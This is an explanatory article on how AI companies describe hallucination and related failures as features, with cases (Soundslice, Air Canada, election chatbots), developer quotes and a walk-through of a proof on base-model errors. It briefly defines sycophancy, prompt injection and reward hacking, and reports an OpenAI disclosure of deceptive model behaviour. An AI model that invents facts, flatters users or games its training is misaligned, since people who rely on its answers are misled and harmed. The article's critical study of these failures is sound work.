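# How AI developers reframe persistent model failures as features, and what that does to safety

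## What does it mean to call an AI failure a feature?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes present false or unsupported statements as fact, which is usually called hallucination. Developers have reduced hallucination but not eliminated it. The same is true of sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests), prompt injection (wrongly following instructions hidden in material the model reads) and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by a route its designers did not intend). Some developers, consultants and commentators describe such faults as useful, unavoidable or normal. Programmers have an old joke about doing this, "it's not a bug, it's a feature." The description matters when a company decides which problems to record, test for and fix before release.

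In 2025, ChatGPT was telling guitarists to open an account on Soundslice and import ASCII tablature, a rough guitar notation typed in ordinary keyboard characters. Soundslice, a website that turns photographs of sheet music into music users can play back, had no such function. *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025) describes how the company puzzled for weeks over screenshots of ChatGPT conversations that kept appearing among the photographs in its error logs. About five to ten arrived each day for a month or two, according to PC Gamer. Soundslice eventually built the importer, which made ChatGPT's false answer true without any change to the model.

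That answer was a bug if ChatGPT is meant to answer accurately. Holovaty calls it misinformation, and the AI Incident Database (2025), a public catalogue of AI failures, lists it as an incident. It was a limitation if the model lacked reliable information about a small company's product. A generous observer could call it creative, since the model had in effect proposed a function worth building. It was also expected behaviour, because nothing in how these models generate text guarantees that the text is true. All of these descriptions can be accurate at once, but each supports a different response: repair the model, warn the users, keep the behaviour, or do nothing.

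Some false answers, such as a wrong election date, are hard to see as creative. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, asked current chatbots about the US elections. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4, 2026, a day late. ISD judged that 12 percent of the answers to its general English prompts could mislead a voter. *AI Hallucinations*, an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, describes making things up as a possible bug in software that writes news stories, but as central to human creativity. Whether a fabrication counts as a bug or a feature therefore depends on the use as well as the output.

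### How a language model produces a false answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far, and the software picks one of the likelier candidates. Raising a setting called temperature makes the software choose less probable tokens more often, so the writing is more varied. No step in this process checks whether the text is true, which is a central point of *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion article in Scientific American.

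The probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a large body of text, which produces a base model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that statements in this text aren't labelled true or false. A large model rarely misspells because spelling follows consistent patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. For the research paper behind that article, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. When a model has no information about a date, its probabilities spread across the calendar, so each attempt can give a different date.

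Most people use an assistant rather than a base model. Developers make an assistant by training a base model further to follow instructions and answer questions, and by adding safeguards and tools such as web search. An assistant can abstain, for example by replying that it does not know. Anthropic has traced part of how this works in its Claude models. According to VentureBeat's account of the research, Claude has a mechanism that holds back an answer by default, and recognising a familiar subject switches it off. The model can then hallucinate if it recognises a name but has no facts to go with it.

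On that view, a false answer is a malfunction in a useful mechanism, whereas for the base model it is the ordinary output of a text predictor. People who disagree about whether hallucination is "just how these systems work" may be talking about different systems.

### Why failure is hard to define

Ordinary software has, at least on paper, a specification that states what the program should do with each input, and an output that does not match it is a bug. According to *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021), a machine-learned component has no such specification, and its engineers expect some wrong predictions, so a single wrong output does not show that anything has broken. Developers cannot tell by reading the program either. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the company's researchers did not understand how models do most of what they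 do.

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) defines failure using a standard relation in requirements engineering, D, S ⊨ R. This means that, given assumptions about the environment (D), a system that behaves according to its specification (S) should satisfy the requirements (R). With a learned system, S comes from the data and D is only partly known. A failure is a set of circumstances, within the conditions the system is meant for, in which it breaks a requirement. The paper's example is a car with automatic braking, tested in a simulator. Failing to brake for a child is a genuine failure, but failing in extreme fog may instead show that the engineers never stated the weather conditions the car was meant for.

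Bennaceur and colleagues allow three responses to a failure. Engineers can change the system, refine the requirement, or spell out the conditions of use. Any of these may be right. But only the first changes how the car brakes, while the other two change the standard against which engineers judge it. (Soundslice found a response that is not on the list, which was to change the world until the answer fitted.)

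A system without a complete specification can still fail. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as a departure from correct service, including cases where the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. By that definition, a wrong polling date is a failure of a chatbot meant to answer questions, even if no document at the company mentions polling dates. The paper also defines dependability as avoiding failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. An engineer can therefore expect a certain number of failures and still call them failures, so describing a failure as "expected" does little to excuse it.

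OpenAI has a partial specification, the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a formal framework for model behaviour, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls it a living document that grows as new cases turn up. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) treats factual mistakes as errors that the assistant should try to avoid and whose impact it can reduce by expressing uncertainty. An earlier version also had a heading "Be Creative", which appears in the list of rules in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The two are compatible because a user who asks for a short story wants invention, unlike one who asks for a refund policy, but somebody has to decide which kind of request a given output was answering. Kalai and colleagues' mathematical analysis doesn't settle this, because they divide plausible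 text into valid statements and errors before they begin, and their general argument works for any such division.

Engineers call behaviour that falls outside the design or specification an anomaly, whether or not it causes harm. An anomaly that could have caused serious harm but did not is a near miss. Soundslice lost some development time and nobody was hurt, but the output was still an anomaly.

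### Five kinds of reframing

Reframing means describing a failure as intended, useful, informative or normal. It takes roughly five forms, and speakers often mix them.

- The failure is inherent. Hallucination "isn't a system failure" but the natural result of computing with probabilities, in the words of Thoughtworks' *We need to treat AI hallucinations as a feature, not a bug*, from a technology consultancy.
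- The failure is valuable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of a balance "between creativity and perfect accuracy", as Fortune (2023) reported.
- The failure is informative. Bennaceur and colleagues treat each failure as diagnostic evidence that the system, the requirements and the assumptions do not fit together.
- The failure is no worse than what people do. A model that guesses is like a student who bluffs in an exam, a comparison that Kalai and colleagues use to explain the behaviour and that others could use to excuse it.
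- Checking is the user's job. Tim Sanders, an executive at the software marketplace G2, recommends "trust, but verify" in Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025).

These are different sorts of claim, and different evidence counts against each. The claim that a failure is inherent is about what is technically possible, and it does not come only from people with something to sell. *The Hallucination Problem*, from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, also denies that hallucinations are bugs. The claim that a failure is valuable needs evidence that the falsehoods contribute something. Bown objects in *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong* that people can be creative without getting all their facts wrong.

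Calling a failure informative is the least worrying of the five, at least as Bennaceur and colleagues mean it, because the information goes straight into a cycle of analysis and repair. Claiming that an AI product is no worse than the alternative requires a measurement and a fair comparison. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a test by the broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, of how often different tools uncritically exposed users to false claims spread by foreign states. Chatbots did better than traditional search engines, but the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, so the claim was true of only one of the two AI products. Finally, telling users to check the output mainly assigns them the burden of the failure rather than describing it.

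### Reframing and reclassification

Reclassification means changing a failure's formal status, so that people record it, test for it or act on it differently. Software companies do this every day in issue trackers, the databases where they log problems. Google's documentation for its own tracker defines a bug as behaviour that differs from what should happen or what is documented, and a feature request as a wish to improve a product that already works as intended. An engineer can also close a report as "Won't fix (Intended behavior)", after which it needs no further action except possibly verification. Chromium's *Life of a ChromeOS Bug* puts such reports in a group named "No-Action".

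Closing a report as "intended behaviour" does not stop the behaviour or the complaints about it. On the public Google Issue Tracker, one user asked Google to reopen such a report because many new comments were still coming in.

A company can reframe a failure without reclassifying it. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia, the airline's chatbot had suggested to a grieving customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after booking. Air Canada's policy did not allow it. The airline argued that the correct information was available elsewhere on its website, as Business Law Today recounts, which amounts to saying that checking was Moffatt's job. Yet its representative had already admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading, and had told Moffatt that the airline had noted the issue so that it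 could update the chatbot. For all its arguments before the tribunal, the airline had still marked the fault for repair. (The argument failed anyway. The tribunal member asked why customers should have to double-check one part of the website against another, according to Manatt's *AI Gone Wild*, and Moffatt won.)

An engineer can close a report as intended behaviour, so that the failure is never fixed, without any executive publicly describing it as creativity. The harm therefore depends mainly on the failure's formal status. Public talk matters chiefly if it changes that status, for instance by giving the person who sorts the reports a ready-made reason to close them.

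In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) read 7,401 reports from five open-source projects and found that 33.8 percent of those labelled as bugs were something else, such as feature requests or gaps in the documentation. As a result, an average of 39 percent of the files marked as defective had never contained a bug. The more dangerous mistake was rare, as only 2.8 percent of feature requests turned out to be bugs. That is somewhat reassuring, but the study sampled only reports that developers had marked as fixed, so it could not have included a real defect that somebody had closed as intended behaviour.

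### Three safety functions that could weaken

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the gradual process by which an organisation comes to treat departures from its standards as normal. If milder descriptions of AI failures do damage safety, the damage should be visible in the three functions that limit the consequences of a known failure. Each would leave different evidence if it weakened.

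Error reporting brings a failure to someone who can act on it. A sign that reporting is failing would be fewer reports while outside tests, such as ISD's, found errors as often as before, or a growing share of reports closed as intended behaviour with no change to the model. A fall in reports alone is weak evidence, since the model may have improved. Soundslice shows how easily an error signal can disappear. Holovaty discovered ChatGPT's false answer only because the screenshots counted as errors in the company's logs. Once the site supports tablature, they presumably no longer do, and the logs would not reveal whether ChatGPT had begun inventing another function.

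Testing standards fix what counts as a failure and how much of it is too much. Here the thing to look for is a threshold that drops, or a measure that changes, after a model has done badly on the old one. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
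| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The o4-mini model is slightly more accurate than the other model, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. If a company stopped counting wrong answers separately from abstentions, it would no longer see that difference, even though neither model had changed.

Caution before release is the willingness to hold a product back because of test results. A problem is launch-blocking if it stops a release until someone resolves it. It is an accepted risk if the organisation has formally decided to tolerate it and stated why. Caution has weakened when a problem that used to block launches no longer does, even though its measured rate and severity are unchanged and the organisation has added no safeguard and given no written reason. Much of the evidence for this is in internal records. Competition could also explain the change, because companies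 in a race may release flawed models whatever they call the flaws. Axios reported that AI makers were putting speed and scale ahead of reducing hallucination, and quoted Sanders as saying that "accuracy costs money." To attribute the change to reframing, one would want to see renamed failures stop blocking releases while equally frequent and serious failures that kept their old names still blocked them.

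## What have AI developers said about hallucination?

Since 2023, leading AI developers have called hallucination useful, expected and inherent, nearly always admitting in the same statement that it was a problem. Some retellings included the praise without the admission. The praise seems to have become rarer since about mid-2024.

### "Usefully wrong"

In March 2023 Microsoft announced Copilot, an assistant that works inside Word, Excel and its other office programs. In its launch post, Microsoft (2023) promised that Copilot would write first drafts in Word for the user to edit. It said the drafts would sometimes be right and sometimes "usefully wrong", but Copilot would "always put you further ahead." Microsoft executive Jared Spataro said at the launch that a usefully wrong answer is "not perfect, but still gives you a head start", according to Freethink's *Microsoft unveils AI Copilot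 for its 365 apps*.

Microsoft's claim that Copilot helps even when it is wrong is reasonable for a draft that needs reordering, but the word "always" is harder to defend. Shaver's *Microsoft justifies incorrect AI answers by claiming they're 'usefully wrong'* quotes CNBC, which illustrated Microsoft's position with a birthday email that gives the wrong date. Copilot still saves the sender some typing if they catch the mistake, but a sender who misses it would have done better to write the email unaided. Later in its launch post, Microsoft did address this problem, promising to prompt users to "review, fact-check and adjust content". Shaver also reports that Jaime Teevan, Microsoft's chief scientist, said the company would make mistakes and promised to "address them quickly".

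By October 2023 Microsoft had narrowed "usefully wrong" to brainstorming. A Microsoft newsletter article said that if you ask Copilot for 20 presentation titles, most won't suit, but one or two may lead you to a good one. A dull title makes no factual claim, so it isn't a hallucination. The same article called it "crucial to check" that generated content is correct. UC Today's *Microsoft: Generative AI Can Be 'Usefully Wrong'* (2023) speculated that the company wanted to separate odd suggestions from misinformation. If so, the separation did not last. In October 2024 Microsoft's training page *Examine the art and science of working with AI* still told customers that Copilot "doesn't always get it right" and that "those outputs" were usefully wrong.

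### "Expected", "an added bonus" and "magic"

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was more sober when the CBS programme 60 Minutes asked him in April 2023 whether Google was seeing many hallucinations. "Yes, you know, which is expected," he replied (Murray, 2023, in Fortune). He added that nobody in the field had solved the problem and that whether anyone could was "a matter of intense debate". Google had given its chatbot, Bard, a button for checking answers with an ordinary search. Fortune reported that year that Pichai also acknowledged that invented information can be dangerous in a search engine, with the example of a parent looking up a dose of Tylenol.

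O'Brien (2023) surveyed opinion for the Associated Press that August in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will...*. Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, told the agency that every current model hallucinated to some extent, because the models "predict the next word" and would sometimes do so inaccurately. Shane Orlick, president of Jasper, which sells marketing software that runs on other companies' models, said that "hallucinations are actually an added bonus" because customers reported getting angles they would never have thought of. But Orlick also said of companies such as Google that "they have to fix this problem."

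O'Brien also reports Sam Altman's remark about balancing creativity and accuracy, made on a campus in Delhi in June 2023. Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist who builds systems that invent recipes, had told Altman that a hallucinated recipe is a serious problem. Altman predicted that hallucination would be in "a much, much better place" within a year and a half or two years, and that people would no longer be talking about it by then. He said a model would need to learn when its user wanted creativity and when they wanted accuracy. He also joked that nobody on Earth trusted ChatGPT's answers less than he did.

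In September 2023 Altman spoke with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, at the company's annual conference. Benioff had delivered his best-known line on hallucinations in a keynote speech some hours earlier: "They call them hallucinations. I call them lies." ITPro's *AI, hallucinations and Foo Fighters at Dreamforce 2023* points out that the line suited Salesforce commercially, because the company was presenting itself as the trustworthy AI supplier.

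Benioff asks Altman a milder question in Salesforce's edited transcript, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*: what is most complex about dealing with hallucination? Altman answers that much of the systems' value is "heavily related to the fact that they do hallucinate", because they can come up with new ideas. He says people want them to be "creative when you want and factual when you want". A developer could take the "naive" approach and forbid a model to say anything it isn't completely sure of, he says, but the model would lose "the magic that people like so much."

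Altman applied the word "magic" to a model that is willing to say something uncertain. ITPro reported that he credited hallucination with giving generative AI its magic, and left out his wish for factual answers on demand. Bown's essay on creativity, which Nautilus also ran as *When AI Hallucinates* (2023), left it out too. Altman had invited the misreading by conflating speculation with hallucination. A model that offers a speculative idea and labels it as speculation has not hallucinated. Later in the conversation, Altman spoke of flaws rather than features, remarking that creative work can tolerate "the flaws in our current systems quite well".

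### Karpathy's post and its retellings

In a post on X on 9 December 2023, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who was working there at the time, made the clearest statement that hallucination is a feature. He wrote that "hallucination is all LLMs do", referring to large language models. In his account, a prompt starts a "dream", the model continues it from a hazy recollection of its training text, and people call the result a hallucination only when it is false. He put a search engine at the other extreme. It returns existing documents, so it never hallucinates, but it also never produces anything new, which he called a "creativity problem".

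Karpathy then recognised that people really object to hallucination by an assistant such as ChatGPT, which is a more complex system than the model inside it. He listed ways to reduce it, including supplying the model with real documents, comparing several of its answers to the same question, and giving it tools. He admitted to being "super pedantic" and concluded that hallucination is the base model's "greatest feature", but that "The LLM Assistant has a hallucination problem, and we should fix it."

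The first half is true only if "hallucination" means everything a language model generates, true or false. OpenAI and most other people use the word for false statements, which are not all that a model generates. Only the second half is about the product that the public uses, and people retelling the statement tended to leave that half out.

- Willison (2023), a programmer's weblog, quoted the opening paragraphs and stopped at the point where the model is "doing what it always does".
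- The Decoder's *Here is an interesting take on LLM hallucinations by Andrej Karpathy* began by reporting that Karpathy considers hallucinations the models' great strength. It mentioned the trouble with assistants and the possible remedies, but omitted the sentence about fixing the problem.
- Neowin's *Bug or a feature? AI "dream machines" actually don't have hallucination problem, expert says* covered both halves in the article, but only the first in its headline.

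None of the three misquoted Karpathy, but someone who read only Neowin's headline would have come away with the opposite of his view of chatbots.

### From "inherent feature" to "stubbornly hard"

In May 2024 Nilay Patel, host of The Verge's podcast Decoder, told Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI demonstrations still carried the disclaimer "Check this info", and suggested that the technology would be ready when it no longer needed one. Pichai answered that hallucination was "still an unsolved problem" and "in some ways" an "inherent feature", which makes the models creative enough to write a poem about Thomas Jefferson in Patel's style. He added that language models "aren't necessarily the best approach" for always getting facts right, which was why Google tied them to its search results. He said Google's measures of factuality were improving each year, "but it's not solved."

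In a less famous part of the same interview, Pichai came closer to excusing an actual failure. A Google demonstration had highlighted advice to open the back of a broken film camera, which would ruin the film. Pichai agreed that nobody wants to expose their film, but said that experts had reviewed the answer and thought it acceptable, and that it made sense if the pictures were "not that valuable". He was describing conditions under which a particular wrong answer would be right, which general talk about creativity does not do. But he also counted the answer among the things Google had to keep improving.

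Later that month AI Overviews, the AI summaries in Google's search results, recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a rock a day. Google called such answers isolated incidents, according to GZERO Media's *Google Search is making things up*. This didn't strictly contradict Pichai, since a fault can be both inherent and rare, but people told that errors are "isolated" will probably expect fewer of them than people told they are "inherent". The Verge reported that Google was removing embarrassing results by hand, so its staff evidently treated at least those answers as faults.

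At Anthropic's first developer conference in May 2025, a reporter asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about hallucination. "It really depends how you measure it," he said, adding that he suspected models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though "in more surprising ways". According to BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans*, this was part of his argument that hallucination would not stop Anthropic from reaching AGI, meaning AI at or above human level. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reported that he repeated the comparison at a second event and limited it to well-defined factual settings. Novyny.LIVE's *Anthropic stated that AI models "hallucinate" less than humans* called the claim difficult to confirm. Even if it is true, rarer but more surprising errors may be harder for users to catch.

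Altman's two years had run out by June 2025. That September, an OpenAI article by Kalai and colleagues called hallucination "stubbornly hard to fully solve" and acknowledged that "ChatGPT also hallucinates", although GPT-5 did so significantly less than earlier models. The article attributes hallucination partly to tests that reward guessing, and nowhere praises it. It also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. But a Computerworld headline, cited in an IIT Library guide to AI, said that OpenAI "Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable". Kalai and colleagues do hold that some errors are inevitable when a model learns to predict text, but the headline applied this claim about base models to the finished product, as had happened with Karpathy's post.

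In November 2025, Google's Sundar Pichai warned in an interview that people should not "blindly trust" AI tools and should use them alongside other sources (BBC, *Don't blindly trust what AI tells you, says Google's Sundar Pichai*). He said the best current technology was "prone to some errors" (Claridge, 2025, *Don't 'blindly trust' AI, says Google boss*), and that users "have to learn to use these tools for what they're good at". Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, replied that Google should take more responsibility rather than pass concerns about accuracy to its users (BOOM, *Sundar Pichai Warns*).

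### Has praise given way to admission?

The evidence from 2026 is mostly indirect. By June Microsoft had removed the "usefully wrong" passage from its training page, perhaps as part of a general rewrite. According to the business magazine Inc., in the spring it was advertising a version of Copilot in which one model critiques another's research, and claimed that the resulting reports were more accurate than those of rival tools. Anthropic had a user tutorial called *Why do AI models hallucinate?* online in August. When Pichai returned to Decoder in May, he reluctantly acknowledged that one of Google's search features was more opinionated than it should be (PPC Land, 2026), though this was an admission about the feature's tone more than its accuracy.

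OpenAI made a much graver admission in September 2026, when it said it did not believe the industry had "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026) reports that this statement accompanied a disclosure of deceptive behaviour by models, so it shows candour about deception, not hallucination.

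The main statements sort as follows.

| Date | Speaker | Kind of reframing | Admission in the same statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft | Valuable; checking is the user's job | Copilot will sometimes be wrong |
| April 2023 | Pichai | Inherent ("expected") | Nobody has solved it |
| August 2023 | Daniela Amodei | Inherent | Every model does it |
| September 2023 | Altman | Valuable | Users also want factual answers |
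| December 2023 | Karpathy | Inherent and valuable, in base models | Assistants have a problem to fix |
| May 2024 | Pichai | Inherent and valuable | Unsolved |
| May 2025 | Dario Amodei | No worse than people | The errors are more surprising |
| September 2025 | OpenAI | None | Stubborn, and present in ChatGPT |
| November 2025 | Pichai | Checking is the user's job | Prone to errors |

Nobody in the table treats a hallucination as a clue to what needs repair, although OpenAI's 2025 analysis comes close. Developers have admitted the problem from the start and have advised checking the output throughout. Praise for hallucination mostly stopped after May 2024, except on Microsoft's training page.

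These are a few quotable remarks by people in different jobs, so the pattern may partly reflect who was asked what. Two changes could also explain it. Companies were selling drafts and poems in 2023 and research reports by 2026, and invented content has no value in a research report. Hallucination has also become less common. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more") that Stanford researchers found the newest models hardly ever invent references. Almost half of the weaknesses the researchers followed had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. Three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with the user.

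### The dispute over the word

Critics of the developers often agree with Karpathy about how a language model works. The linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien that language models "are designed to make things up. That's all they do." Bown suggests that everything GPT produces is a hallucination. But Karpathy and Bender disagree about what the models are fit for. Karpathy concludes that hallucination is a feature, while Bender concludes that it "isn't fixable" because the technology does not suit the uses proposed for it.

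In a 2024 paper and again in Scientific American, the philosopher Michael Townsen Hicks and two co-authors propose replacing "hallucination" with "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They argue that when Macbeth hallucinates a dagger, his eyesight, which normally represents the world, has malfunctioned. A chatbot, they say, is not designed to represent the world, so its false statements are not malfunctions, and even its true statements are bullshit. They fear that "hallucination" misleads the public about the technology, encourages people to see chatbots as human, and shifts blame away from programmers and users. They argue for these effects in the essay but do not measure them.

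In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander also objects to the word "hallucination", but for nearly the opposite reason. He says a false answer is a guess. Training rewards lucky guesses and does not punish wrong ones, so even a one-in-a-million chance is worth taking. People rarely guess at such long odds because they would be embarrassed, but a model has no shame. Alexander considered calling such answers "lies", Benioff's word, but decided against it because the model is giving its real best guess. He treats the result as an alignment failure, in which the model pursues what its training rewarded instead of what its users want.

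Hicks and co-authors doubt that a chatbot's outputs connect to any internal representation, whereas Alexander thinks the model internally represents its guess as unlikely to be right. Anthropic's finding that Claude declines by default to answer questions on unfamiliar subjects supports Alexander's view, since Claude must somehow distinguish what it recognises from what it doesn't. That makes "bullshit" a better description of a base model than of a modern assistant. The fault also looks more repairable, because a developer can train the assistant to act on that distinction.

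Other writers complain that the word has changed its meaning. The blog post *I'm Not Lying, I'm Hallucinating* traces it to the 1970s, when it could describe a program that failed to summarise a text accurately, and credits Karpathy with shifting its meaning from a prediction error to something closer to a dream. A critic quoted by Willison finds the term "nearly worthless" now that people use it for any mistake, including a poor summary, and not only for outright inventions. A company that counted inventions and other mistakes together could not tell from the total which it had reduced.

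### What can be said for the developers

Much of the criticism relies on shortened quotations. The full quotations show that Altman wanted models to give facts when asked, Karpathy wanted hallucination fixed in assistants, and Pichai conceded that language models were not necessarily the best way to get facts right every time. Telling the public in 2023 that false answers were "expected" was also more honest than promising accuracy, and probably safer.

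Altman was also right that extreme caution has drawbacks. The more careful model in the SimpleQA comparison abstained on about half the questions. A model that answered only when certain would presumably abstain more often, and some of the answers it withheld would have been correct. This is a good argument for letting a model express doubtful ideas as long as it says they are doubtful. It doesn't show that the false statements themselves have any value, which is what Orlick's phrase "added bonus" implies.

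Bown illustrates the difference with a supermarket app that suggested recipes from whatever was in a customer's basket, a creative task with no single right answer. The app recommended a chilled "aromatic water mix" that would have produced chlorine gas. The recipe was original, but the app left the customer to judge whether it was safe to drink.

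## Is hallucination unavoidable, and is any of it useful?

When Sundar Pichai called hallucination an "inherent feature" that makes models creative, he was claiming both that it is unavoidable and that it is useful. Whether it is unavoidable is partly a mathematical question, and the answer depends on the system. A base model must produce some falsehoods, but an assistant doesn't have to if it can decline to answer. The evidence that hallucination is useful is weaker, and the best of it comes from cases where someone checked what the AI had invented.

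### Why a base model makes errors

A language model that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and neither does one that only copies out documents from an error-free library. A proof that models must err has to rely on something these two lack. Kalai and colleagues' September 2025 paper relies on the way developers train a base model, which is to fit it as closely as possible to the statistical pattern of its training text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a peer-reviewed version of the same argument. Both versions assume that the training text contains no errors, so a real model, whose training text does contain them, should do worse.

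The central idea of the proof is that writing valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. The proof uses a language model as a classifier, a program that sorts texts into valid and invalid, and shows that a model that classifies badly must also generate errors.

1. Take all the plausible texts that a model might produce and divide them into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which gives errors no probability. The model has its own distribution, p̂. Its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to errors.
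2. Set a test. Half the items are valid texts drawn from p, and the other half are errors picked at random from E.
3. Use the model to mark the test. A text passes as valid if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The share of items that this method gets wrong is err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").

The two error rates then obey this inequality:

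err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts that pass the threshold and the total that p gives them.

The classifier can pass a false text or fail a valid one. A false text that passes makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Valid texts that fail have twice as much probability in the training text as in the test, because only half the test consists of valid texts. The total probability the model gives to texts below the threshold must be within δ of their total in the training text. Valid texts can account for little of the model's total, at most |V|/|E|, because there are only |V| of them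 and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must fall on errors.

A birthday example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model knows nothing about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has probability 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects them all. It is right on the half of the test made up of errors and wrong on the valid half, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7 percent, and the model's true error rate, 364/365, is only slightly higher.

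### Birthdays that appear once

A real model's training data includes some birthdays and not others. To estimate how many are missing, Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing. The fraction of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 of a birdwatcher's last hundred sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is roughly one in five.

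So if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The number of birthdays that appear once indicates how many never appear at all, and the model can only guess at those. Its errors need not include the birthdays it saw once, which it may well remember.

The exact statement subtracts some corrections. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

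err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, sr (the "singleton rate") is the share of them that are one-offs, and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for a birthday. With a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20 percent, the corrections other than δ take off about one percentage point, leaving 19 percent. With only a million examples they take off about 12 points and the guarantee drops below 8 percent, so the "20 percent" is really a statement about very large collections. Kalai and colleagues also describe a procedure with δ equal to zero that would err on no more than about 20 percent in the billion-example case. The bound is therefore close to the best that a model of this kind could achieve.

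National capitals appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is about zero. The bound therefore allows any error rate, even zero, and models rarely get capitals wrong.

Other errors come from a poor model, not missing information. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. Models receive text as tokens, not letters, which makes counting letters awkward. But DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word and found one D. Invented book and article references are probably errors of this kind too. Authors publicise their work, so most references should appear repeatedly in the training text, yet models were notorious for making them up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Stanford researchers found that the newest models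 hardly ever invent references, which fits that explanation and means a company would have been wrong to call the problem inherent.

### Why the bound does not cover an assistant

The argument depends on δ being small. In a base model it usually is, because training penalises the model for giving low probability to text that occurs. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling those probabilities would reduce the penalty, so training tends to make the adjustment. Statisticians call this agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies calibration. A calibrated weather forecaster's average forecast chance of rain should at least match the share of days on which it rains.

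Calibration in this sense means resembling the training text rather than recognizing gaps in one's knowledge. In the single-birthday example, the guessing model could be replaced with one that always replies "I don't know", while the training text always gives the date. The classifier still rejects the true date, so err_iiv is still 1/2. But the new model avoids error by imitating the training text badly. It puts all its probability on a reply that never occurs there, so δ equals 1 and the bound falls below zero.

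Adding many "I don't know" responses to the training text would not be enough, because the proof already allows for training text that contains them. A model fitted to such text presumably learns how often other people abstain, which has little to do with whether the model itself has the answer.

However, developers stop fitting the model to text when they turn it into an assistant. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less so afterwards. The 2025 paper concludes, in a heading, that "hallucinations are inevitable only for base models." Its counterexample is a program that uses a database and a calculator to answer questions such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The 2026 version adds that a properly trained assistant should be poorly calibrated, since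 it should not hallucinate.

The database program shows that hallucination is not logically unavoidable, but nobody would buy it. Experiments are needed to find out whether a capable assistant can abstain at the right moments. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten fairly small models from five families just before each wrote its first word. It compared each model's strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention. Given a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the models leaned more strongly towards answering the answerable one about 81 percent of the time, so they carried information about which questions they could not answer. Even so, they leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11 percent in the best model to 41 percent in the worst.

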